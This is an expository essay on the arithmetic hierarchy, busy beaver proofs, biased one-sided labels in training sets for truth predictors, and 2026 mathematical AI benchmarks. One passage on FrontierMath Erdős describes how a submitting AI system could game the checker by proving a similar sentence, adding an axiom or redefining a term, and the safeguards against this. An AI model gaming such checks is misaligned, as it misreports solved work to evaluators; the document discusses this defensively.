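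The true Π2 sentences do not form a Δ2 set. Suppose a program settled on the right label for every Π2 sentence. The diagonal construction that produced G gives a Π2 sentence E that is true exactly when, for every stage, the program labels E "false" at some later stage. If E is true, the program settles on "true" and labels E "false" only finitely often, so E is false. If E is false, the program settles on "false", so E is true. Either way there is a contradiction, so no such program exists. There is none for the Σ2 sentences either, because we could use it to label each Π2 sentence by labeling its negation and reversing the result.

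Permission to revise therefore raises the table for final labels by one level. Σ2 and Π2 now have the one-sided answers that Σ1 and Π1 had before:

| Level | Can a program settle on "true" for exactly the true sentences? | Can a program settle on "false" for exactly the false sentences? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Δ0 | yes, with no change | yes, with no change |
| Σ1 and Π1 | yes, after at most one change | yes, after at most one change |
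| Σ2 | yes | no |
| Π2 | no | yes |
| Σn and Πn, n ≥ 3 | no | no |

### Provisional proofs

Proofs can be provisional too. R. G. Jeroslow's experimental logics, from 1975, are programs that accept texts as justifications for sentences and may later drop those justifications. In *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, Godziszewski calls a sentence recurring if the program accepts it infinitely often, and stable if, from some time on, the program always accepts it on the same justification.

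Suppose the program accepts "there are only finitely many twin primes" based on its current bound. If there are infinitely many, the program eventually finds a pair above each bound and replaces the bound, so the sentence is recurring but not stable. A logic is convergent if all its recurring sentences are stable. The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are exactly the Δ2 sets.

Jeroslow also extended Gödel's theorem to these logics. If a convergent experimental logic is consistent, includes the theorems of PA, and includes every logical consequence of its own theorems, it misses some true Π1 sentence. A provisional labeler can still get every Π1 sentence right in the end, because it doesn't have to label every logical consequence of its true-labeled sentences as true. If all the true Π1 sentences are added to PA as axioms, every true Σ2 sentence becomes a theorem, because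 it follows from the true Π1 sentence obtained by replacing its first variable with the right number. No false Σ2 sentence becomes a theorem, since all the theorems are true. A program that settled, for each sentence, on whether it is a theorem would therefore settle on the right label for every Σ2 sentence, which is impossible.

Godziszewski uses this framework to propose that the knowable part of mathematics is the part on which a revising procedure settles. Mathematicians already accept the search for a proof as a method, and its answer changes at most once, from "no" to "yes". Godziszewski argues that they should then also accept one change from "yes" to "no", and any longer finite series of changes.

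He then adds to PA only the Π1 sentences independent of it. These are all true, and PA already proves the other true Π1 sentences, so the consequences are the same as before and are not Δ2. He concludes that independent sentences are not learnable, and that this explains why people find them hard. But his proof concerns everything that follows from PA and those sentences together, and the set of independent Π1 sentences is easy to learn in his sense. A program can start by answering "independent" for each Π1 sentence and change that answer, at most once, if it finds a proof or a refutation in PA. Calling a truth knowable because some procedure settles on it is also a problem, since the person who runs the procedure may never be able to tell that it has settled.

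### Why no time limit is safe

No program can compute, for every Σ1 sentence, a stage after which its provisional label no longer changes. If one could, a labeler could wait until that stage and then make the label final. That labeler would be sound and would label every false Σ1 sentence "false", which no sound labeler can do.

A data set has to be finished at some point, and the simplest way is to set a time limit and label every program still running at the limit "never halts". This label is wrong for every program that halts later. Since no program is wrongly labeled as halting, the errors bias the data, and in general nobody can find out how many there are.

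Suppose 400 programs are labeled "never halts" because they were still running at a time limit, and exactly three of these labels are known to be wrong. A computer could run all 400 programs until three had halted, and the other 397 labels would then be certainly correct. Knowing the number of errors is therefore enough to determine which labels are correct, so no program can compute that number for every batch. Raising the time limit can remove errors, but it cannot show that none are left.

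### Busy beaver numbers

For small Turing machines, mathematicians have found time limits that correctly separate the machines that halt from those that run forever. In 1962 Tibor Radó proposed the busy beaver game, which concerns the n-state machines that halt when started on a blank tape (all 0s, infinite in both directions). BB(n) is the number of steps in the longest of these runs. It exists for every n because there are only finitely many n-state machines.

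A machine with n states that is still running after BB(n) steps never halts. *Measuring Decidability as Related to Busy Beaver Numbers* (2026) gives the example of BB(4) = 107. If a 4-state machine runs for 108 steps, we can label it "never halts" and the label is final.

No program computes BB(n) for every n, because such a program would decide which machines halt. But a program can approach each value from below by running all the n-state machines side by side and showing the length of the longest run that has finished so far. That number never decreases, and it stops changing once it reaches BB(n).

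*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a 1983 competition in Dortmund produced a 5-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. This provisional value for BB(5) was already final, because no 5-state machine that halts runs longer. Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this, but the proof came in 2024.

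### How the proof labels the 5-state machines

Running Marxen and Buntrock's machine is enough to show that BB(5) is at least 47,176,870. The claim that no 5-state machine halts after more steps is a Π1 sentence, and proving it required a correct label for every relevant machine.

There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state machine's table of instructions. The proof avoids checking most of them by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine needs it, with one branch for each way to fill it. If a machine runs forever without reaching an empty entry, the instruction that would go there makes no difference. Once mirror images and renamed copies are also removed, 181,385,789 machines remain.

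Running the machines was enough for the label "halts", which 48,379,894 of them received. All but 183 of these halted within the step limits of the test for loops; the 183 needed a separate, longer run. The other 133,005,895 machines never halt, and each needed a proof of that:

| Kind of proof | Machines that never halt |
| --- | --- |
| The machine enters a loop | 126,994,099 |
| Closed set built from short blocks of tape symbols | 6,005,142 |
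| Closed set built from repeated words on the tape | 6,577 |
| Closed set described by a finite automaton | 23 |
| Closed set described by a finite automaton with weights | 17 |
| Reduction to another machine with a proof | 24 |
| Individual proof | 13 |

Loops account for over 95% of the machines that never halt. In the simpler kind, the machine returns to an earlier configuration, with the same state, head position and tape, and so repeats forever. In the other kind, the pattern repeats further along the tape.

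Most of the remaining proofs work by induction. They describe a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and show that no step leads out of the set. The machine therefore stays in the set and never halts. The set can be much larger than the set of configurations the machine visits, so it can have a simple description even if the machine's behaviour is complicated.

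These methods left thirteen machines undecided. One of them, Skelet #1, runs chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters a loop. It is named after Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet and whose 2003 program left 43 machines undecided. The formal proof for another of his machines, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

The work came out of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022. Most of its contributors have no academic position. A contributor known as mxdys put the whole proof into Coq, a proof checker like Lean. Coq checks the list of machines, the methods and the individual proofs, and runs the methods itself as part of the check. The check took about 13 hours on a laptop at first, and later 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Someone who trusts Coq only has to read a 121-line file that states the theorem and defines its terms.

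Earlier results relied more on trust. In his 1983 proof that BB(4) = 107, Brady inspected printouts for the last machines and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The Coq proof confirms his value. The proof for five states now also exists in Lean, a second proof checker. According to the July 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR*, Marcelo Fornet used the language model Claude to translate all but two of the machines' proofs, and the last of the two followed on 25 July 2026.

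### Six states

Nobody knows the value of BB(6). The current record holder, a machine mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more steps than a tower of exponents 10^(10^(10^...)) whose height is itself the value of an enormous tower. No computer could run a machine for that long, so even a proof of the exact value would not give a usable time limit, and the labels would have to come from reasoning about the machines.

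BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 608 undecided machines as of 30 October 2026, down from 1,064 at the end of July, with equivalent machines counted once. Part of the recent progress comes from AI systems that write proofs. All the undecided machines have run for at least 10^13 steps without halting.

Running past a time limit without halting is weak evidence that a machine never halts. The Busy Beaver Challenge's *Massively Collaborative Research* lists a 6-state machine that halts after about 10^36 steps. A computer simulating a billion steps per second, one by one, would need more than 10^19 years to get there. The August 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), records that in that month alone contributors reported that eight of the undecided machines halt. They simulated four to the end, using methods that skip over long stretches of the run, and gave proofs for the other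 four, one of them informal. A data set with a time limit shorter than these machines' runs would label all eight "never halts".

### Antihydra

The best-known undecided machine is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reduces its behaviour to simple arithmetic. A number x starts at 8 and a counter starts at 0. At each step, the counter goes up by 2 if x is even and down by 1 if x is odd, and then x is replaced by 3x/2, rounded down. The machine halts if the counter ever reaches −1, which happens once the odd numbers outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

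| x | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counter afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

"Antihydra halts" is Σ1, so its provisional label is "false". After 2^38 rounds, about 275 billion, the counter stood above 2^37. If even and odd numbers behaved like independent fair coin flips, the probability of the counter ever falling from there to −1 would be less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000. To derive this bound, let r be the probability that the counter ever drops one below its current value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to drop by 3, which has probability r³. So r = 1/2 + r³/2, and the solution that applies here is about 0.618. Reaching −1 from 2^37 would take more than 137 billion of these one-step drops, so r is multiplied by itself that many times.

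This argument is about coin flips, but the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, ... involves no chance. Nobody has proved that its even and odd terms balance out. A proof would have to deal with the powers of 3/2, and a similar question about them, posed by Kurt Mahler, has been open for decades. John Conway called such claims "probviously" true. Blanchard and colleagues warn that such arguments can fail, and that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably never does.

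Most of the other undecided 6-state machines also resemble the Collatz problem. They have not halted yet, so their provisional label is "never halts", but for some of them the same kind of heuristic predicts that they will halt eventually. For one machine, BusyBeaverWiki puts the chance of halting at 2 in 5. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes an AI system that found exact arithmetic descriptions of eleven more undecided machines, with formally verified proofs that the descriptions are correct. Each description gives a condition under which the machine halts. It is still unknown whether any of these conditions will be met, so none of the eleven machines has a final label.

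### Larger machines

Machines with more states can encode famous problems. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle run this machine for that many steps and learn whether the conjecture is true.

A 748-state machine searches in the same way for a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this, by Gödel's second theorem. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of BB(748) either, because such a proof, combined with a calculation showing that the machine is still running after BB(748) steps, would give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent.

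The smallest number that works is probably far below 748. In September 2026 a Twitter user who had been using the language model GPT-6 Astra claimed to have a 256-state machine whose halting is independent of ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for that month lists the formal check as still in progress. Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10).

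## What one-sided labels do to a training set

If a truth predictor's training labels come from search alone, every labeled Σ1 sentence is true and every labeled Π1 sentence is false.

### The first-quantifier shortcut

A predictor can match every label from search by using only the first quantifier. It outputs "true" if the sentence begins with "there is" and "false" if it begins with "for every". But this predictor is wrong about every true Π1 sentence, including "for all numbers x, 1 + x = x + 1", and every false Σ1 sentence.

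Training changes a predictor to reduce its errors on the labeled sentences. Once this rule has brought the errors to zero, learning about primes or sums cannot reduce them further. A predictor that was right about every sentence would also make no errors, so training on these labels favors neither predictor over the other. Both would also get a perfect score on a held-out test, which uses labeled sentences kept back from training.

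Suppose the data set contains only Π1 sentences, all labeled "false". Adding the negation of each sentence with the label "true" makes the two labels equally common, but the negations are Σ1 sentences, so a predictor can still get every label right by answering "false" to Π1 sentences and "true" to Σ1 sentences. For example, "every x satisfies x · x ≠ x + 6" is false, and its negation, "some x satisfies x · x = x + 6", is true. Leaving the "not" in front instead of moving it inwards hardly helps, since the predictor only has to reverse its answer when a sentence starts with "not".

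Adding Δ0 sentences doesn't help much more. They come with both labels, so a predictor that answers "false" to every "for every" sentence now makes errors, for instance on "every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes". But a predictor that checks whether the quantifier has a bound can learn the Δ0 sentences separately and still answer "false" to every unbounded "for every" sentence. Removing this shortcut requires adding true Π1 sentences, whose labels have to come from proofs.

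### A thousand invented sentences

Adding proofs keeps the shortcut from scoring perfectly, but the bias remains. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 Π1 sentences are true and 400 are false. Search refutes 250 of the false ones, and a sound theory proves 200 of the true ones.

| | True | False | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuted by search | 0 | 250 | 0% |
| Proved | 200 | 0 | 100% |
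| All labeled | 200 | 250 | 44% |
| Unlabeled | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 60% |

A predictor that always answers "false" is right about 400 of the 1,000 sentences, or 40%. Its score on the labeled ones depends on where the labels come from:

| Source of labels | Accuracy on labeled sentences | Accuracy on unlabeled sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 250 of 250, or 100% | 150 of 750, or 20% |
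| Search and proofs | 250 of 450, or 56% | 150 of 550, or 27% |

With the negations added, 900 sentences have labels, and exactly half of them are true. The first-quantifier rule still gets 56% of the labeled sentences right (500 of 900) and 27% of the unlabeled ones.

A predictor that gives probabilities has a similar problem. It is calibrated if, for example, 44% of the sentences to which it gives a probability of 44% are true. The simplest predictor that is calibrated on the labeled Π1 sentences gives 44% to every sentence. Among the unlabeled sentences 73% are true, so its probability is 28 percentage points too low. Its mean squared error there is about 0.278, so training on the labels has made it less accurate than a predictor that gives 50% to every sentence, which has an error of 0.25.

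The size of the distortion follows from how often each kind of sentence gets a label. The odds of "true" among all the sentences are 600 to 400, or 1.5. Labels reach a third of the true sentences and five eighths of the false ones, so the odds among labeled sentences are

1.5 × (1/3) ÷ (5/8) = 0.8,

which is 200 to 250. A predictor that looks at the content of a sentence faces the same calculation within every group of sentences that it cannot tell apart. To undo the distortion, someone would have to know what fraction of the true and of the false sentences in the group got labels, and that depends on the truth values of the unlabeled ones.

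### Learning from positive and unlabeled examples

Machine learning has methods for data in which only one class gets labels. That class is usually called "positive", so in a search through Π1 sentences the positive examples are the false ones. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a biological case in which a database lists proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes, but no database lists proteins that are not involved.

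They assume that each positive example has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever its features. For a sentence x, this gives

P(x has a label) = P(x is false) × c,

and therefore P(x is false) = P(x has a label) / c. One can train an ordinary classifier to predict which sentences have labels, and divide its output by c. With labels from search in the invented example, c is 250/400, or 0.625. If 30% of some kind of sentence have labels, the formula concludes that 48% of that kind are false.

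Elkan and Noto estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over labeled examples that it did not train on. The estimate is exact if the classifier's probabilities are correct and the features of each labeled example leave no doubt that it is positive. In a test on artificial data with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled 20% of the positive points and estimated c as 0.1928 from 20 held-out examples.

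Without an assumption like this, the data do not determine c. Bekker and Davis explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2018) that a label can be missing because there are few positive examples or because positive examples have a low chance of being labeled. The 250 refuted sentences could be all the false ones, or a quarter of 1,000 false ones.

Elkan and Noto could test their method against the right answers because earlier manual work had identified 348 positives among their 4,906 unlabeled protein records. Nobody can run that test on a set of unlabeled Π1 sentences that includes open problems.

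### Small counterexamples and short proofs come first

With a limit of a million tests per sentence, a search refutes every Π1 sentence that has a counterexample below a million and no others. Pólya's conjecture, which first fails far above that limit, would stay unlabeled. The labeled sentences are therefore not a random sample of the false ones. Each false sentence's chance of being labeled is either 1 or 0. A number like 0.625 is only an average of those chances, and that average can differ between kinds of sentences.

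Suppose the 1,000 invented sentences come in two kinds, and counterexamples to kind A tend to be smaller. Even with the correct overall value of c, Elkan and Noto's formula now gives wrong answers for both kinds:

| Kind | Sentences | False | Refuted by search | Estimated share false | Actual share false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 250 | 220 | 70% | 50% |
| B | 500 | 150 | 30 | 10% | 30% |

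Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, write that most data of this type have this bias, for example because labels go to positive examples that are easier to obtain or more obviously positive. A learner can correct for the bias if the chance of a label is known for each kind of example. Search refutes one in five of the false sentences of kind B, so each refuted one should count five times. But that figure depends on how many false sentences search has missed, and as with programs still running at a time limit, no program can compute that number for every batch. If search refutes none of the false sentences of some kind, there are no refuted examples of that kind to weight.

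Bekker and Davis also describe a weaker assumption, that a positive example is less likely to get a label the more it resembles a negative one. The classifier's probabilities are then wrong, but it still ranks the examples in the right order. This assumption partly fits search, because a false sentence whose first counterexample is enormous passes many tests, as a true one does. But "every number is smaller than 10^30" is plainly false, and a search that counts up from 0 will not refute it in any reasonable time. A classifier that learned which sentences search refutes would rank it among the likely truths. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) calls biased labels "a particularly challenging setting".

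Labels from proofs have their own bias, toward sentences with short proofs. "For all numbers x, 1 + x = x + 1" gets its label almost at once, while Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years. When labels come from both proofs and counterexamples, statisticians would call the missing ones "missing at random" if, among sentences the predictor cannot tell apart, true and false ones were equally likely to have a label. But the two searches need not succeed equally often. In the invented example, the success rates are a third for proofs and five eighths for counterexamples, and running either search longer changes them.

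### Held-out accuracy measures only the easier part

Let L be any sound labeler, and let C be the set of sentences that it eventually labels. A program can compute the truth value of any sentence in C by running L until the label appears, then printing it. The program always halts on these sentences because L eventually labels each one, and its answer is correct because L is sound. No program can do this for all Π1 sentences.

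Every data set taken from L's output lies inside C, so the training and test sentences both come from C. Held-out accuracy therefore measures performance only on sentences that one could label with 100% accuracy by waiting for L's output. Two predictors that agree on C get the same score even if they disagree about every other sentence.

The sentences in C are "easier" only in the sense that some program gets the right answer on every one of them. They can still be hard in practice. Labeling all the 5-state Turing machines took decades, and some waits are longer than any computer could manage. A program also cannot in general tell which sentences belong to C, because the wait never ends for sentences outside it.

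A predictor's test score bounds its accuracy on all the sentences. If a fraction q of the sentences have labels and the predictor is right about a fraction a of those, its overall accuracy is between qa and qa + (1 − q). In the invented example, q is 0.45, so a predictor that is right about every labeled sentence could be right about anywhere from 45% to 100% of the thousand sentences.

The standard guarantees of learning theory have the same scope. Under the definition of "probably approximately correct" learning in *On Characterizations of Learnability with Computable Learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022), a learner given enough examples must, with high probability, find a rule whose error is close to the smallest error of any rule in a chosen class. Error here means error on the distribution that the examples came from. If they came from L, the guarantee is about the sentences that L labels, weighted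 by how often they enter the data set.

*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024) discusses a learner that guesses whether a statement is provable before anyone has tried to prove it. The paper suggests testing these guesses on a held-out part of mathlib, a library of mathematics whose proofs have been verified by the proof checker Lean. Every theorem in the library has a proof, so a learner that always answers "provable" would get a perfect score. Adding the theorems' negations, which are unprovable if the theory is consistent, would prevent this, but the test would still contain only statements that have already been proved or disproved.

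### The same limit for programs in a hurry

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove a related theorem about data that a program has to generate quickly. The theorem concerns NP-hard problems, such as SAT, into which every problem in NP translates efficiently.

If a formula is satisfiable, a choice of truth values that makes it true is a short certificate that anyone can check quickly. Nobody knows of short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas. The problems whose "no" answers always have short certificates form the class coNP. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different, which would mean that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP differ.

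Yehuda and colleagues define a sampler as a program that uses random bits to produce an instance of the problem together with its correct label. It is efficient if its running time stays below a fixed power of the instance's length. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Keep a record of the random bits that the sampler used for an instance.
2. Anyone can run the sampler again with the same bits and check that it produces the same instance with the same label.
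3. The bits are therefore a short certificate for the label, whether the label is "yes" or "no".
4. If an efficient sampler could produce every instance of SAT, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate, and NP would equal coNP.

If NP and coNP differ, every efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem leaves out some instances. Classifying the instances it does produce is in both NP and coNP, so it is not NP-hard.

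The recorded bits serve the same purpose as the wait for L's label. NP and coNP also resemble Σ1 and Π1, with "there is a short certificate" in place of "there is a number". For arithmetic, though, the argument needs no unproved assumption, because it is a theorem that no program lists all the true Π1 sentences. A slow program can label any SAT formula by trying every choice of truth values, so a complete data set for SAT would require only enough time, while even unlimited time would not be enough for Π1 sentences.

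A task that is not NP-hard can still be difficult. For example, deciding whether a number has a prime factor below a given bound is in both NP and coNP, but nobody knows a fast method for it on ordinary computers. Yehuda and colleagues accept that the task left by a sampler need not be trivial.

They also describe an extreme case that resembles the first-quantifier shortcut. Let H be a set of strings that any efficient sampler hits with a probability that shrinks to zero as the strings get longer. Build a new problem by putting one bit in front of each string. A string that starts with 1 gets "yes" if the rest is outside H, and a string that starts with 0 gets "yes" if the rest is in H. Since the rest is almost always outside H, a learner trained on such data can predict almost every label from the first bit alone.

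Yehuda and colleagues state that H can be NP-hard, but they prove only that samplers rarely hit it. There is reason to doubt the stronger claim, because a program can easily generate satisfiable formulas, and an efficient translation from SAT to membership in H would turn those formulas into members of H. The first-quantifier shortcut doesn't depend on any of this, since it follows from how search works.

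### A test with database queries

Yehuda and colleagues also ran an experiment on query containment. A database query asks for all combinations of entries that meet certain conditions. One query is contained in a second if, in every possible database, every result of the first is also a result of the second. Deciding containment is NP-hard for their class of queries.

They drew random pairs of queries, using settings that made containment hold about half the time, and labeled the pairs with a theorem prover. The prover is slow, so they made 99 more pairs from each labeled one by making changes that cannot affect the label. For example, if p is contained in q, it is still contained in q after one of p's variables is replaced throughout p by another of p's variables. They trained five neural networks, each on 15 million pairs. The networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new pairs, made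 the same way from newly drawn and labeled pairs.

The networks scored lower on two other test sets. One consisted of all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions. Answering "not contained" every time would have scored above 90% on this set. The other had 250,000 pairs, with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other. The networks did worst on this second set, although about half of its pairs were cases of containment, as in their training data.

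The experiment shows how much a test set made by the training procedure can overstate a predictor's performance. It is weaker evidence about the theorem, which concerns instances of unlimited length. Instance size may also explain part of the drop, because the training data mixed many sizes and each of the two new sets had only one. The check was possible only because a slow solver could label both new sets in full, which no solver can do for every set of Π1 sentences.

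### Sentences built around a known answer

The main remedy is to choose the truth value first and then construct a sentence that has it. To make a true Σ1 sentence, a generator can start with x = 100 and y = 12 and compute 100² − 61 · 12² = 1,216. This gives "there are x and y with x² = 61y² + 1,216", with a witness known in advance.

Labeling a Σ1 sentence false requires a reason why no witness exists. For example, every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. In "there are x and y with x² = 60y² + 1,203", the right side always leaves remainder 3, so the sentence is false. Its negation, "for all x and y, x² ≠ 60y² + 1,203", is a true Π1 sentence. When the generator includes the negations of both examples, it supplies true and false sentences for each quantifier, so the first quantifier alone no longer predicts the label.

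But a predictor can now score 100% by checking remainders. This is real mathematics, unlike relying on the first quantifier, but it works on every sentence only because the generator used no other reason for falsehood. Equations that have no solution for a deeper reason never appear in the data. A generator that used a hundred reasons for falsehood would make the task harder and more varied, but it would still leave out sentences that are false for some other reason.

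A generator whose labels are always correct becomes a sound labeler if it is run with every possible sequence of random choices, a few steps of each at a time. Like every sound labeler, it misses infinitely many true Π1 sentences. However, a generator can give every true Σ1 sentence some chance of appearing. It picks a finitely checkable condition and a number at random, and if the number satisfies the condition, it outputs the sentence "some number satisfies this condition."

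It is not known whether every problem in NP has an efficient generator even for all its "yes" instances. Yehuda and colleagues cite a 1990 result by Laura Sanchis that if some problem in NP has no such generator, then P ≠ NP.

Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained a network on symbolic integration, the task of finding a function with a given derivative. Differentiating is much easier than integrating, so they started from the answer. They picked a function, differentiated it, and used the derivative as the problem. Ernest Davis objected that the resulting problems are not diverse and do not represent the difficulty of integration. According to Yehuda and colleagues, the relative sizes of the two functions may also reveal information.

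The distribution of sentences depends on how the generator samples, not on which questions mathematicians ask. Suppose the generator picks x and y at random up to 1,000 and then computes N from x² = 61y² + N. A value of N with six solutions in that range is six times as likely to appear as a value with one. True sentences with many small witnesses are therefore overrepresented, and a true sentence with no witness in the range never appears.

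### When training on generated answers is optimal

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016) gives a positive result about problems of this kind. The theory concerns guesses made with too little time to compute the answer. Suppose a car passes with the license plate 7614829, and someone offers a bet on whether the number is prime. It isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and the density of primes of that size suggests a probability of about 22% that it is prime. With more time, one could find that it equals 271 · 28,099 and so isn't prime.

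We can't tell from a single plate whether 22% was a good estimate, but we can measure how well the method behind it does on average over many plates. This is why a problem in Kosoy's theory always includes a distribution of questions. An efficient estimator is optimal if no other efficient program has a lower mean squared error on that distribution, except by an amount that becomes negligible in the long run.

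Kosoy calls a problem samplable if an efficient program can generate questions from approximately the right distribution, each with an estimate of its answer that is approximately right on average. Individual estimates may contain random errors as long as these cancel out. A generator that outputs each question with its correct answer meets this condition for the distribution of its own questions.

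Every samplable problem has an optimal estimator that trains on generated examples. The estimator runs every program up to some length l, for a limited time, on l^4 generated questions and adds up the squared differences between the program's outputs and the generated answers. It then applies the program with the smallest total to the question at hand. For l = 30 bits, this means running about two billion programs on 810,000 questions each. The procedure is efficient in theory because l grows only with the logarithm of the available time, but it is impractical as it stands.

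Kosoy compares samplable problems "very roughly" to an average-case version of the problems in both NP and coNP, the same two classes that appear in the theorem about samplers. Yehuda and colleagues stress that a model trained on such data learns an easier problem than the original. Kosoy shows that training can find the best efficient predictor for the distribution the generator produces. These claims are compatible, but the best efficient predictor may not be useful. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, then for some problems an estimator that always answers 1/2 is optimal.

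Kosoy also gives a condition under which an optimal estimator for one distribution is optimal for another. Roughly, the ratio of a question's probability in the new distribution to its probability in the old one must be bounded, and an efficient program must be able to estimate that ratio. The condition can hold when the generator produces moderately too many sentences with many small witnesses. It fails when the generator never produces certain sentences, unless they are also negligibly rare in the new distribution. A generator whose labels somebody can justify never produces an open conjecture, so the result does not apply to a distribution with a substantial share of open conjectures.

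## Label sources in current mathematical AI systems

Several benchmarks published in 2026 compare AI systems on fixed sets of open conjectures that the systems try to settle. Since nobody knows the answers in advance, each label has to come from a system's submission, and a benchmark can yield only labels that its checker can confirm.

### Objects that a program can check

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of 50 unsolved problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that measures progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem comes with a verifier, a program that tests whether a submitted object has the required properties. It is feasible to test an object this way, but not to find one by brute force. Most of these problems amount to Σ1 sentences, with the submitted object as the proposed witness. The verifier cannot accept an argument that no witness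 exists, so it can confirm that a sentence is true but never that it is false.

Epoch AI estimates, from rough guesses about each problem, that 10% to 40% of them are unsolvable in this format, because the object a problem asks for may not exist or may be too large to check. In September 2026, Epoch AI removed an algebra problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. It had already left out problems that ask for an object most mathematicians believe doesn't exist, such as a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. If someone proves that an object doesn't exist, mathematicians have to judge the proof in the usual way.

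Existence can be easier to check than nonexistence even when there are only finitely many candidates. One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. "Such a table exists" is a Δ0 sentence, but there are 2^446,224 tables to try. A computer can check a correct table in moments, but nobody knew of a comparably short certificate that none exists. In August 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reported a solution and credited three people and Claude, and Epoch AI marked the problem as solved.

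*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang and Motwani, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. For some problems, the task is to find an exact formula for a number known only as a long decimal. The checker compares the formula's value with the known digits.

For these problems the one-sidedness is reversed. "The formula equals the number" is Π1, because it means that for every k the two differ by less than 10^−k. A mismatch refutes the formula, but agreement to any finite number of digits doesn't prove it. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote HorizonMath's description of accepted formulas as "best regarded as conjectures until proven". They also object that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement and so don't fit either benchmark.

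### Proofs of either answer

Their own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, accepts proofs instead of objects. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. From the 652 that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose the ones he considered most difficult and interesting, which gave 68 conjectures. Each is written as a sentence in Lean, and a system must submit a Lean proof of either the sentence or its negation. A system can therefore solve a false conjecture by proving its negation, but it can't solve a conjecture that Lean's axioms don't settle.

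A system could prove a similar sentence instead of the conjecture, add an axiom, or redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The checker therefore compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof. Accepting the result still requires trusting the checker, its isolated environment and the core of Lean.

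Adamczewski and Bloom gave five language models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, GPT-6 Astra proved two more and disproved one more, for a total of three "true" labels and two "false" ones. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without settling any, and these failures provide no label.

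Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the set's 68 originally open problems as solved by 29 October 2026, counting solutions from anyone. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

Three of the 68 conjectures show what the proof format adds to search. They concern the number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark includes one conjecture for each value.

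Coloring the whole plane involves infinitely many points, but a theorem by Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős reduces the question to finite sets of points. If every finite set can be colored with k colors, so can the plane. The theorem uses the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's standard axioms. A program can go through all the finite patterns of points at distance 1 and calculate how many colors each needs. A pattern that needs seven would show that the answer is 7, but no number of patterns that need fewer would show that the answer is 5 or 6. The labels that search eventually provides depend on the true answer:

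| True answer | "Exactly 5" | "Exactly 6" | "Exactly 7" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | no label | no label | no label |
| 6 | false | no label | no label |
| 7 | false | false | true |

A Lean proof could supply any of the missing labels, if one exists.

### An earlier run on Erdős problems

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov, Shirobokov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a prover on Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The system fills in "True" or "False" and proves that the conjecture is equivalent to that value, and this proof provides the label.

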